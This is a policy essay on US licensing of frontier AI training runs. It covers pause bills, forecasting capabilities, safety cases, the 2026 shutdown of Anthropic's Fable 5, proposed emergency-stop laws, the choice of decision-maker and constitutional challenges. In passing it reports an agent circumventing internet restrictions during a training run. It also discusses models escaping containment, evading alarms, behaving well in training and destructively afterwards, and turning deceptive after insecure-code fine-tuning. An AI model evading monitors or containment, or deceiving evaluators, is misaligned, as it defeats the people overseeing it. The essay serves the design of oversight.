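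Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but not every group that worries about superintelligence has. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors and called for "a more measured approach". Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Their main concern is that China would continue. That objection is stronger against a pause than against a permit, because a pause stops well-protected runs along with reckless ones. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the pause would begin without them.

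The bill's prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according to Landes. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for the pause to top the party's agenda "on day one". But the two versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The sponsors would have to reintroduce them, win over moderate Democrats and overcome a probable veto, which takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The bill is therefore unlikely to become law in its present form while President Trump is in office. Voters also passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres, but they complained mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the votes are weak evidence of support for training permits.

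### Evidence about a model that does not exist

An official deciding on a training permit has no finished model to test, unlike an aircraft inspector, who can fly a prototype. The official has to rely on predictions and on the precautions around the run.

Laboratories predict a large model's performance from smaller ones. They train several models with increasing amounts of computation, C, and measure each one's loss, L, which is a score for how badly it predicts the next token. The results usually lie close to a curve:

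L = E + A × C^(−b)

E is the loss that would remain however much computation the laboratory used. The laboratory chooses A and b to fit the smaller models. Suppose the part of the loss above E shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase in computation. If that part is 0.50 at 10^24 operations, it should be 0.50 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 at 10^26.

Officials care about abilities, though, and a small improvement at each step of a task can greatly increase the chance of completing it. If breaking into a computer takes ten steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it succeeds in about 11% of attempts (0.8^10). At 95% per step, it succeeds in about 60%. A forecast of 90% per step, give or take five points, therefore implies an overall success rate anywhere from about 20% to 60%. *Certified Safe* concedes that existing methods may not detect abilities that emerge suddenly.

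This difficulty is smaller for reinforcement learning, which starts from a model that officials can test before they decide. They can find out whether it is already good at attacking computers, but they still have to estimate how much the run will improve it. A curve for next-token loss does not directly predict success at the tasks the model will practise.

A developer can offer firmer evidence of security and containment, because both have to be in place before the run. An outside team can test them by trying to steal a dummy set of weights or to reach the internet from inside the training environment. Containment still depends partly on the forecast, because an environment that can contain the starting model may not contain the model that exists ten weeks later.

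A monitoring plan covers the case where the forecast is wrong. *Certified Safe* suggests running small tests very often, medium-sized ones often and the full set at regular intervals. Testers also have to draw out abilities that a checkpoint does not show by default, for example by fine-tuning a copy of it. Otherwise they will underestimate what a determined user could get the model to do. A model might also behave well during training and destructively afterwards, so officials should put less weight on a reassuring result than on an alarming one.

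Monitoring achieves little unless someone has decided what will stop the run. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Sanders's office, quotes commitments by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to pause or halt development if safeguards fell behind, and says none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to honour them. OpenAI did stop a run later that month, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, but the company decided when to stop and for how long. A permit could specify beforehand what would trigger a halt, such as the first unauthorised contact with an outside computer or a test score above a stated level. Officials would then not have to order an expensive halt on ambiguous evidence.

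A safety case combines all this evidence into one argument. *Certified Safe* borrows a notation from aviation and railways that arranges the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims supporting it, and evidence such as a test result at the end of each branch. The developer makes this argument about the finished model, after training. A safety case filed before training would need a different main claim, because nobody can show that a model will be safe before it exists. The developer might instead be able to show that the run will not harm outsiders even if the model turns out far more capable than forecast.

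For example, the developer might claim that the model has a one in 50 chance of escaping the training environment, and that an alarm has a one in 20 chance of missing the escape. Multiplying these gives a one in 1,000 chance of an undetected escape, but only if the two failures are independent. A model skilled enough to escape is probably also better at avoiding the alarm. If the alarm missed half of such escapes, the chance would be one in 100. Much of the official's work would be finding hidden connections like this one.

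A training permit should therefore cover the run and its precautions, and a second decision should cover the finished model before anyone uses it widely, including inside the laboratory. This would rely less on forecasting than requiring the developer to promise that the model will be safe, though officials would still need forecasts to decide how strong the precautions should be.

### The terms that make a permit strict or lenient

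Because the evidence is so uncertain, the burden of proof will decide many cases. Under *Certified Safe*, the developer has to satisfy the agency on every requirement, so inconclusive evidence leads to refusal. Under the U.S. Senate's 2024 bill, the same evidence would have led to release, because the office had to determine that a risk was "insufficiently mitigated" before it could act.

The law also has to specify how much risk is acceptable, separately from how certain the official must be. The usual civil standard, "more likely than not", is inadequate by itself, because it would permit a run with a one in 200 chance of catastrophe, which is 99.5% likely to go well. A better rule might require 95% confidence that the chance of an escape is below one in 1,000. To show this through testing alone, a developer would need about 3,000 realistic trials without an escape, since a system that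 escaped once in 1,000 trials on average would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999^3,000). Showing that the chance is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials.

A developer cannot test a model before the training run that produces it. If officials required proof from testing for the whole run, they would have to refuse almost every application. They could reasonably require it for things the developer can test repeatedly, such as the automatic shutdown, and accept a reasoned argument for the rest.

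Proposals also differ in whether officials can block training at all, and in what happens if they do nothing:

| Proposal | Could officials refuse a training run? | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Yes | The run cannot start |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Yes, if the law includes a development licence | The developer has no licence |
| ControlAI | Yes | The developer has no licence |
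| Belfield | Only in the later phase | Training goes ahead in the first phase |
| U.S. Senate (2024 bill) | No | The developer may release the model |
| Sen. Blackburn's office | The summary mentions no such power | Release depends on the programme's requirements |
| Sanders and Casar | Accounts differ, but the pause bars advanced development | The pause continues |

A deadline has little effect unless the law specifies what happens when officials miss it. Automatic approval would reward a developer for filing an application too long for the office to finish reading, while automatic refusal would give the office little reason to hurry. Refusal is the safer default for a short list of dangerous runs, but the developer then needs a way to force a decision, such as asking a court to set a date. Automatic approval could work for a run that closely repeats an earlier one, provided someone checks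 that it does.

The length of the deadline also matters. American drug law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to block a new medicine until 1962, when Congress extended the period to 180. The 2024 AI bill allowed 90 days, counted only from when the office accepted the developer's notice. An overworked office could have gained time by finding the notice incomplete.

An official can approve a run that would otherwise be too risky by attaching conditions that somebody can check. An inspector can check a list of the people who may copy the weights, but a condition such as "maintain appropriate security" is too vague to be much use. If the official approved the whole run at the outset, the developer would make the later decisions alone. Justice Jackson identified a similar weakness in the *Chatrie* warrant.

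Requiring renewal at each checkpoint would deal with this, but pausing the run for each renewal would be expensive. If the 40,000 chips in example A cost $2 an hour each to rent, a pause would waste about $1.9 million a day. It would usually be better to let the run continue while officials study the results, and to stop it only if a score has crossed a limit in the permit.

Developers will sometimes need an emergency exception, for example to retrain a model on the night they discover that criminals are using it to attack hospitals. *Certified Safe* requires only notice before fine-tuning that fixes a newly discovered threat, and would generally let the developer keep the model in use. This is sensible for a small repair, but a developer could use the same excuse for a large run. The exception should limit computation and require the developer to justify the run afterwards.

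Appeals can take so long that winning is of little use. Under the U.S. Senate's 2024 bill, a developer whose model the office had prohibited could have requested a second review and then appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. If each stage took its full 90 days, the whole process would have lasted about nine months, and the developer might well have had a newer model by then. The bill gave no comparable appeal to anyone who thought the office had been wrong to approve a model, including the people exposed to the risk.

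## Who should decide, and how neutral must they be?

The value of a permit depends on the judgment of whoever grants it. In the summer of 2026 the US government decided when customers could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although Congress had passed no law on approving AI models. The same officials judged the risks, restricted the models and negotiated with the companies. Their decisions concerned finished models rather than training runs, but they are the closest the United States has come to testing approval without a neutral decision-maker.

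### From a voluntary order to a forced shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model better at attacking computer systems than any before it. An early draft of an executive order would have required a 90-day government review before any such model came out. President Trump rejected it on 21 May out of concern that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web.

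Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, made the review voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers, using classified tests of their ability to attack computers. In the White House's text of the order, the clause disclaiming licensing applies only to the section on frontier models. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already had, and a third prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. If an agency restricted a model under some other law, the developer could not rely on the order to challenge the restriction.

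The Commerce Department did that ten days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter on 12 June told the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the government had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

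Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the danger. Officials had described a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, which essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which the company says other public models could also find. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

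Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, carries out such evaluations. The bureau had sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but Kessler said that they did not have to approve this kind of letter. The government has not disclosed its legal basis. According to Lawfare, it probably relied on regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which would be at least a plausible basis.

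In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), which would be a very vague standard for releasing a model.

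While the controls were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. This was the government's first such request before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to a few partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government, and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. In early August it reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order required, and kept it secret.

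### Was this licensing?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the president now sets the standards for new models, chooses who gets them early and decides when the public may have them. In his view, the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He points out that nothing would stop an administration from secretly giving one political party early access to a model and refusing the other.

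The administration says that the June framework is voluntary and that Commerce used its existing powers over exports. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done something similar. But Kessler weakened the claim that the framework is voluntary. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the order's procedure.

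The two cases differ legally. The letter to Anthropic imposed a licence requirement, but only for access by foreigners and only after release. OpenAI could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 without approval. It waited because the government asked it to, two weeks after Anthropic's models had gone offline, so "de facto licensing" fairly describes its case. Neither case stopped a training run, so this informal system does not reach the stage at which the two-tier rule would require a permit.

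Both cases lacked a decision by someone outside the executive branch. In Anthropic's case, the Commerce Department assessed the danger, ordered the restriction, negotiated over it and lifted it. In *Coolidge* the Supreme Court would not let an attorney general approve a search in his own investigation, and Commerce's role was at least as mixed. The government was also in a separate dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a "supply chain risk" in February. Just Security noted that nobody had explained why Commerce restricted only Anthropic's models, and that some people therefore suspected a vendetta. EFF, a digital-rights group, called export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse".

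No public evidence shows that the June letter was retaliation. But a neutral decision-maker would have helped the government as well as Anthropic, because a judge or panel that had seen the evidence and agreed with the government could have countered the suspicion of retaliation. Instead, House members from both parties had to write to the administration on 18 June to ask for its reasons (Duncan, Washington Post, 2026). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that Commerce publish criteria for restricting a model and that Congress then enact them.

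### Two drafts for stopping a model

Two proposals from later in 2026 would replace this improvised system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary act before having to defend the decision. Anthropic's draft, the AEGIS Act, would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before anyone could stop a model.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AEGIS draft, as reported |
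|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Size of the harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Source of the harm | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks and some crimes by a model without human oversight; a model evading control | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control |
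| Who has to persuade whom | The Secretary, at a hearing before an official the Secretary may choose; later the developer, in court | Commerce, in court |
| Length of the order | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Not reported |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order after a "preliminary determination" that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too close. The order would take effect on delivery, and the developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would have another 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. To keep the model offline for more than 45 days, the Secretary would need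 a final order with written findings.

Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order followed. A developer that asked for a hearing on day 10 might wait until day 40 for an answer and day 45 for a final order before it could sue on other grounds. The judge would then ask whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, a test that is easier for the Secretary to meet than a fresh decision on the evidence. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire, a judge might never examine the evidence. Anthropic's models were under export controls for 18 days, and the Act would have allowed a suspension of that length without ordinary court review.

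Some of the bill's other safeguards are also weaker than they look. The Secretary must apply any published testing methods before making a final finding, but a department that published none would escape this duty. Congress would receive a copy of a provisional order within three days, but the Secretary would have to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this means the risk must exist now but the disaster need not be close, so a model that could help make a weapon next year arguably poses an imminent risk today.

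The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would bar any official, including the president, from using another law to restrict or put conditions on a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge any attempt in court. The clause looks like a response to the June letter, but it might not have stopped it. The letter cited national security without giving details, and the clause applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason. An agency could try to avoid the clause by giving some other reason or none.

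The AEGIS draft has a similar clause. According to CNA, no other department or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, and Business Today adds that Commerce could not do so on its own authority. The reported ban applies whatever the government's reasons, which makes it harder to evade. But it refers to suspending a model, while the June letter formally required only a licence for foreign users. The final wording would need to cover restrictions that force a shutdown in practice, as the FRONTIER Act does with the phrase "purpose or effect".

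### Anthropic's interest, and the objection about speed

Anthropic would be subject to the law it has drafted. In June it proposed rules for developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual research spending exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It had just been through a suspension that its draft would have made much harder to order. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports criticism that $1 billion and 50 casualties are high thresholds. Two members of Congress used the same figures in the FRONTIER Act, so that criticism applies equally to their bill. Anthropic's self-interest shows more clearly in its draft's shorter list of dangers and the requirement to go to a judge first.

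Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the AEGIS draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Its obvious weakness is that a judge might need weeks to understand a model that was already attacking hospitals. Giving the judge emergency powers could reduce this delay. Federal judges can already issue temporary restraining orders within hours, without hearing the other side, for up to 14 days at first, and they approve urgent search warrants by telephone. The risk of delay is therefore only a modest reason to leave the judge out. The more serious difficulty is that Commerce may have ambiguous evidence, and reports of the draft do not specify how convinced the judge must be.

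A better design would combine the two. Commerce could stop a model immediately, but the order would expire after three days unless a judge extended it. If a wrongful suspension costs $20 million a day, ending it after three days instead of 45 would reduce the cost from $900 million to $60 million. The government would lose little protection against a real emergency, because three days should be enough to show a judge why the model is dangerous.

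Supporters of the FRONTIER Act have a different complaint. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Fathom is right that this is the bill's main gap. A training permit is one way to fill it, but a power to order repairs after a bad audit would also fill it and would interfere less.

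The FRONTIER Act's treatment of state law also affects who decides. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered its predecessor, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act would override fewer, mainly those on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Trahan's reworked version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and would expand incident reporting. The changes they report do not concern the Secretary's emergency powers. Keeping stricter state laws would give some protection if the Commerce Department did too little, but not if it abused its power to stop models.

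Other bills are competing with these two. Conner lists the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act as early attempts to deal with frontier risks and the limits on presidential power over models. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks.

### What carries over to starting a run

Both drafts are about stopping a model, and their rules would need changes to work for permits. When the government has to go to court to stop a model, the model stays in use until the judge rules, so a slow or cautious judge protects the developer. A training run that needs a permit can't start until the permit is granted, so such a judge harms the developer.

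The test of imminent danger does not work for training permits either, because before a run starts there is no model to present a danger. A decision-maker who could refuse only on proof of imminent catastrophe would have to approve nearly everything. The decision has to rest on the forecast and the precautions.

Section 8 covers only part of a model's development. It applies to frontier models, which the bill defines as those "trained" with more than 10^26 operations. In example A, which uses 1.2 × 10^26, the model would not pass that threshold until five-sixths of the way through pre-training. On a literal reading, the Secretary could not stop the run before then, although a court might read the definition more broadly. If a model is already above the threshold, the Secretary could stop reinforcement learning on it from the first day. An order would normally also cover later models trained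 largely on the named model's outputs, so distillation would be a poor way to evade it.

Several procedural rules would work well for permits: written reasons, access to the evidence, deadlines, and publication with secrets removed. An exclusivity clause, making the permit process the only way to block a run, would matter even more. A developer that had satisfied a neutral panel would gain little if the Commerce Secretary could still halt the run with a private letter. The clause should include an exception for genuine emergencies, but the Secretary would have to identify something the panel had not considered.

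### The constitutional minimum

American law does not demand much neutrality from officials who grant or withdraw licences. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court reversed a conviction for possessing liquor because the village mayor who tried the case was paid $12 in costs only if he convicted. But in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Court let a state medical board investigate a doctor and then hold the hearing on whether to suspend his licence. Congress could probably let the Commerce Department both investigate a training run and rule on it, as long as the official who decided did not profit from the result.

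The two-tier rule requires more than this, for good reason. A medical board usually judges past events, whereas a training permit depends on forecasts. When the evidence is that uncertain, a reviewing court will struggle to tell a biased decision from an honest one.

The government also has its own interests, because it buys frontier models and wants them for its soldiers and intelligence analysts. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, which the Congressional Research Service describes, directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". An official who answers to the president might rush the approval of a training run because the Pentagon wants the model, or delay it because the developer refuses to sell to the Pentagon.

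Financial interests can be less obvious than the mayor's $12. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about an Nvidia customer. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the investigation has not established otherwise. But Nvidia supplies chips for many of the largest training runs, so a rule against owning shares in AI developers would also have to cover their main suppliers and investors.

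### Four candidates

The body that decides on training permits could be a line agency (an ordinary department under the president), an independent commission, a court, or an expert panel whose decisions a court can review. The ratings below are rough judgments, since nobody has tried any of the four on a training run.

| Candidate | Independence | Technical competence | Speed | Secret evidence | Likeliest capture |
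|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line agency | Low | High, if well funded | Hours | Easy to handle | President or industry |
| Independent commission | Moderate | Moderate to high | Weeks | Manageable | Industry |
| Court | High | Low | Hours if urgent, otherwise months | Manageable | Unlikely |
| Expert panel with court review | Moderate to high | High | Weeks | Members need clearances | Industry |

A line agency would be the easiest to set up. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models for several laboratories, and the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A department can also act quickly, as in June, when Anthropic's models went offline within hours of the letter. Speed is the main advantage of a line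 agency, but it matters much less for permits than for emergency stops. Developers know about a planned training run months ahead, so a decision that takes three weeks instead of three hours does little harm if the developer applies early.

An independent commission would have several members from different parties, with fixed terms that outlast a president. Their disagreements would at least expose a weak decision. The commission's independence would depend on the law that stops a president from dismissing members at will. The Supreme Court has weakened such protections since *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), which let the president remove the head of a consumer-finance agency. A commission that also wrote the rules, ran the inspections and promoted the industry would have some of the same conflicts as the Commerce Department.

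Federal judges are the most independent candidates. They have life tenure, do not need security clearances, and regularly examine classified evidence and trade secrets in private. Judge Rita Lin ruled against the administration when she temporarily blocked the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic (Axios). But that case was about law and procedure, which judges know well, rather than how capable a model would be after ten more weeks of training.

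Judges would not get much practice either. The federal trial court in Washington has 15 authorised judgeships, so if laboratories filed ten applications a year, the average judge would see fewer than one. Granting permits is also unusual work for a court. In 1930 the Supreme Court refused to review a lower court's decision on a radio licence because it regarded the decision as administrative rather than judicial. Courts are better suited to warrants, which the law already assigns to them and which usually require them to decide whether an official has asked for too much.

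A small expert panel would see every application and could learn from earlier forecasts that turned out wrong. One model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing boards, which normally consist of a lawyer and two technical specialists. For AI, one specialist might know how to predict a model's abilities and the other how to secure computers. Government staff would examine the application and argue for or against it, but could not discuss it privately with the panel. This would separate the investigator from the decision-maker without requiring a judge to learn machine learning from scratch.

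Impartial experts are hard to find. Many people who understand frontier training work for the laboratories, used to, or hope to, and may own shares in them worth millions of dollars. Panel members would have to sell such shares and stay out of the industry for some time after they leave the panel, which would shrink an already small pool of candidates. Choosing three members at random from perhaps 20 for each case would make lobbying harder. Members would also need security clearances because the NSA's tests are classified, so an administration could keep out a candidate it disliked by refusing a clearance. A statute could let an outside judge review such refusals.

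The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems would attract attackers. The panel should therefore do as much of its review as possible at the laboratory and keep as little of the material as it can. It could still publish its main reasons, because outsiders should be able to find out if two laboratories with similar plans get different answers. Secret decisions are hard to compare, a problem shared by the American court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance in secret.

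On balance, the expert panel is the best candidate to decide on training permits, while judges should handle warrants and Commerce should be limited to ordering short emergency stops. The reviewing court should defer to the panel on technical forecasts, because the court is unlikely to make better ones. It should be strict about matters it understands better than the panel: whether a member had a conflict of interest, whether officials withheld evidence, and whether the panel treated similar applicants alike.

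## Would a permit for training survive in American courts?

The first laboratory that fails to get a training permit will probably sue, whoever issues the permits. It could argue that the requirement censors speech, that Congress never gave the agency this power, or that officials decided without a fair hearing. Mark and Scher (2025) examine all these challenges in *Governing AI R&D*. They expect an approval scheme to survive if Congress authorises it clearly and includes the right safeguards. They are sympathetic to such schemes, which they consider sound policy. But their argument is stronger for training than for the release of finished models, even though they focus mostly on release.

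### Is training speech?

The First Amendment bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech". A prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that stops speech before it happens, and courts are more suspicious of it than of punishment afterwards. A censor who wrongly refuses permission is seldom blamed, because the public never sees what was suppressed. A permit requirement for training is a prior restraint if a training run is speech, but if it is conduct, like running a chemical plant, Congress can license it with little interference from judges.

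The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, needed a government licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State* (1999) that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, because cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write, to explain ideas to each other. The court withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

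Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

These cases suggest different degrees of protection for different parts of an AI model. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in a readable language and discuss them with colleagues. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, because nobody uses a trillion numbers to explain an idea. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and read *Bernstein* as denying object code protection. *Bernstein* is weak support for this, because the program in that case was source code.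 Readability is also a poor test, because nobody can read a digital music file, yet music is plainly protected. A better distinction is that weights carry no particular message until someone gives the model a prompt, whereas a music file carries a particular performance.

A model's answers are the part most likely to count as speech, at least when a person uses the model to express something. Readers also have a right to receive information, whatever its source. But the law is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a Florida trial judge declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's answers were speech.

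A training permit applies before anyone has used the new model, so the developer's best argument would be that training is how it decides what the model will output. The developer chooses the training texts and rewards some answers over others, much as an editor might. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's selection of posts as expression. The First Amendment also limits government control over the tools of speech, and in 1983 the Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

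The government would reply that the tax singled out the press, while a permit based on computation applies equally to a chatbot and a model that designs proteins. The dangers it wants to prevent during a run, such as theft of the weights or an attack on outside computers, also have nothing to do with anyone's opinions. The government has the stronger position, and a court would probably find some expression in training but uphold the permit under intermediate scrutiny, the test for laws that burden speech without targeting its content. Such a law must serve an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher point out that courts have often upheld limits on what software does, and in one case refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software.

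The result could change if the permit depended on what the model may say. A law that targets content usually faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think a requirement that models withhold bioweapon instructions could pass. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid teaching designated terrorist groups even peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. They concede that some judges may find the risk of losing control over a model too speculative.

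A developer could also object that safety training also changes behaviour it doesn't target. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models sometimes became malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. This makes it harder to show that a rule about dangerous answers doesn't affect other speech. A rule requiring "alignment" with US interests, Lutnick's phrase about Fable 5, would be much harder to defend because it would let officials judge a model's politics.

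### Permits that restrict research

Officials might also attach conditions that restrict people, such as a ban on the laboratory's researchers publishing a new training algorithm, to slow the spread of dangerous methods. A court would treat such a ban as a classic prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional.

In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take their test for research secrecy from that case: publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Justice Potter Stewart wrote those words in a concurring opinion, not for the Court as a whole, but later judges have treated them as a fair statement of how much the government has to prove.

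The government met that burden once, in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). A magazine planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment someone produces it, even in private research. A federal trial judge in Wisconsin blocked the article, reasoning that a nuclear war could end everyone's freedom of speech. The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

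*The Progressive* is a weak precedent for AI. The judge knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet shown comparable destructive power. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence that AI agents can do real damage, but not that publishing a particular algorithm would surely cause a disaster. Permit conditions should therefore control who can copy the weights without restricting research papers.

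### A permit with Freedman's safeguards

Even if a court treated the permit as a licence to speak, the law could survive by following *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state's censors, who conceded that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the procedure required a distributor whose film the censors rejected to sue and prove that the film was lawful, with no assurance of a quick decision.

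The Court held that a censor must act within a short, fixed period and either grant the licence or go to court. There, the censor must prove the film is unlawful, and the court must rule promptly. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse whatever they dislike. The encryption rules in *Bernstein* failed partly because they set no firm deadline for a final decision and gave applicants no meaningful access to a court.

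A training permit could copy these safeguards as follows.

| Safeguard | Rule for a training permit |
|---|---|
| Clear standards | The panel may refuse only because the application fails a requirement listed in the law |
| Short deadline | The panel decides within 30 days of a complete application, or the developer may start |
| Government must sue | After a refusal, the government has 14 days to go to court, or the developer may start |
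| Burden on the government | The government must prove that the application fails a listed requirement |
| Prompt ruling | The court decides within 60 days |

The 14-day and 60-day limits come from a 1971 case about obscene imports, in which the Supreme Court read them into a customs law to avoid striking it down. The whole process would take at most 104 days, so a laboratory that applied four months ahead would have a decision before its planned start. The 30 days allowed for the panel are an assumption, and would be tight for a difficult application.

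The burden of proof is harder to reconcile with a strict permit. Inconclusive evidence leads to refusal under *Certified Safe*, but under *Freedman* it could lead to approval. Congress could close much of this gap by making the requirements concrete. If the law required 3,000 containment trials without an escape, the government would only have to prove that the developer had completed fewer, or that an agent had escaped in one of them, rather than that the run was dangerous. This works for security and shutdown systems but not for forecasts of a model's abilities, where there is no similar number to check.

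Congress may not need these concessions. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require *Freedman*'s procedure in permit schemes for large park events, because officials did not consider what the organisers wanted to say. Clear standards and access to a court were enough. A training permit limited to computation, security and containment should qualify for the same treatment.

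### Does any agency already have this power?

A permit that the president created without Congress would be much easier to defeat. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great political or economic importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had tried to move electricity production away from coal by relying on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction". The Supreme Court held that those words were too vague to let the agency restructure the energy market. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that AI approval rules would raise a major question.

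The government would also get little help from its own interpretation of older laws. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) requires judges to decide for themselves what the statute means.

LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys the laws a president might try to use. The Defense Production Act lets the president put defence contracts first, allocate materials and collect information from companies. LawAI suggests officials could in theory reserve scarce chips for developers that met licensing conditions, but it expects no such attempt, because no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Mark and Scher object that the Act exists to secure supplies, while a permit restricts an activity. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might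 use the Act to compel it to supply its model Claude without usage restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That threat was closer to the Act's purpose than a permit would be.

The Defense Production Act's power to collect information is a better basis for notification. Executive Order 14110 relied on it, and LawAI considers the main public arguments against this use legally dubious, though it finds the order's open-ended reporting requirement unusual. Nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it. The Act is also temporary (its 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025), so even a notification scheme based on it would eventually depend on Congress.

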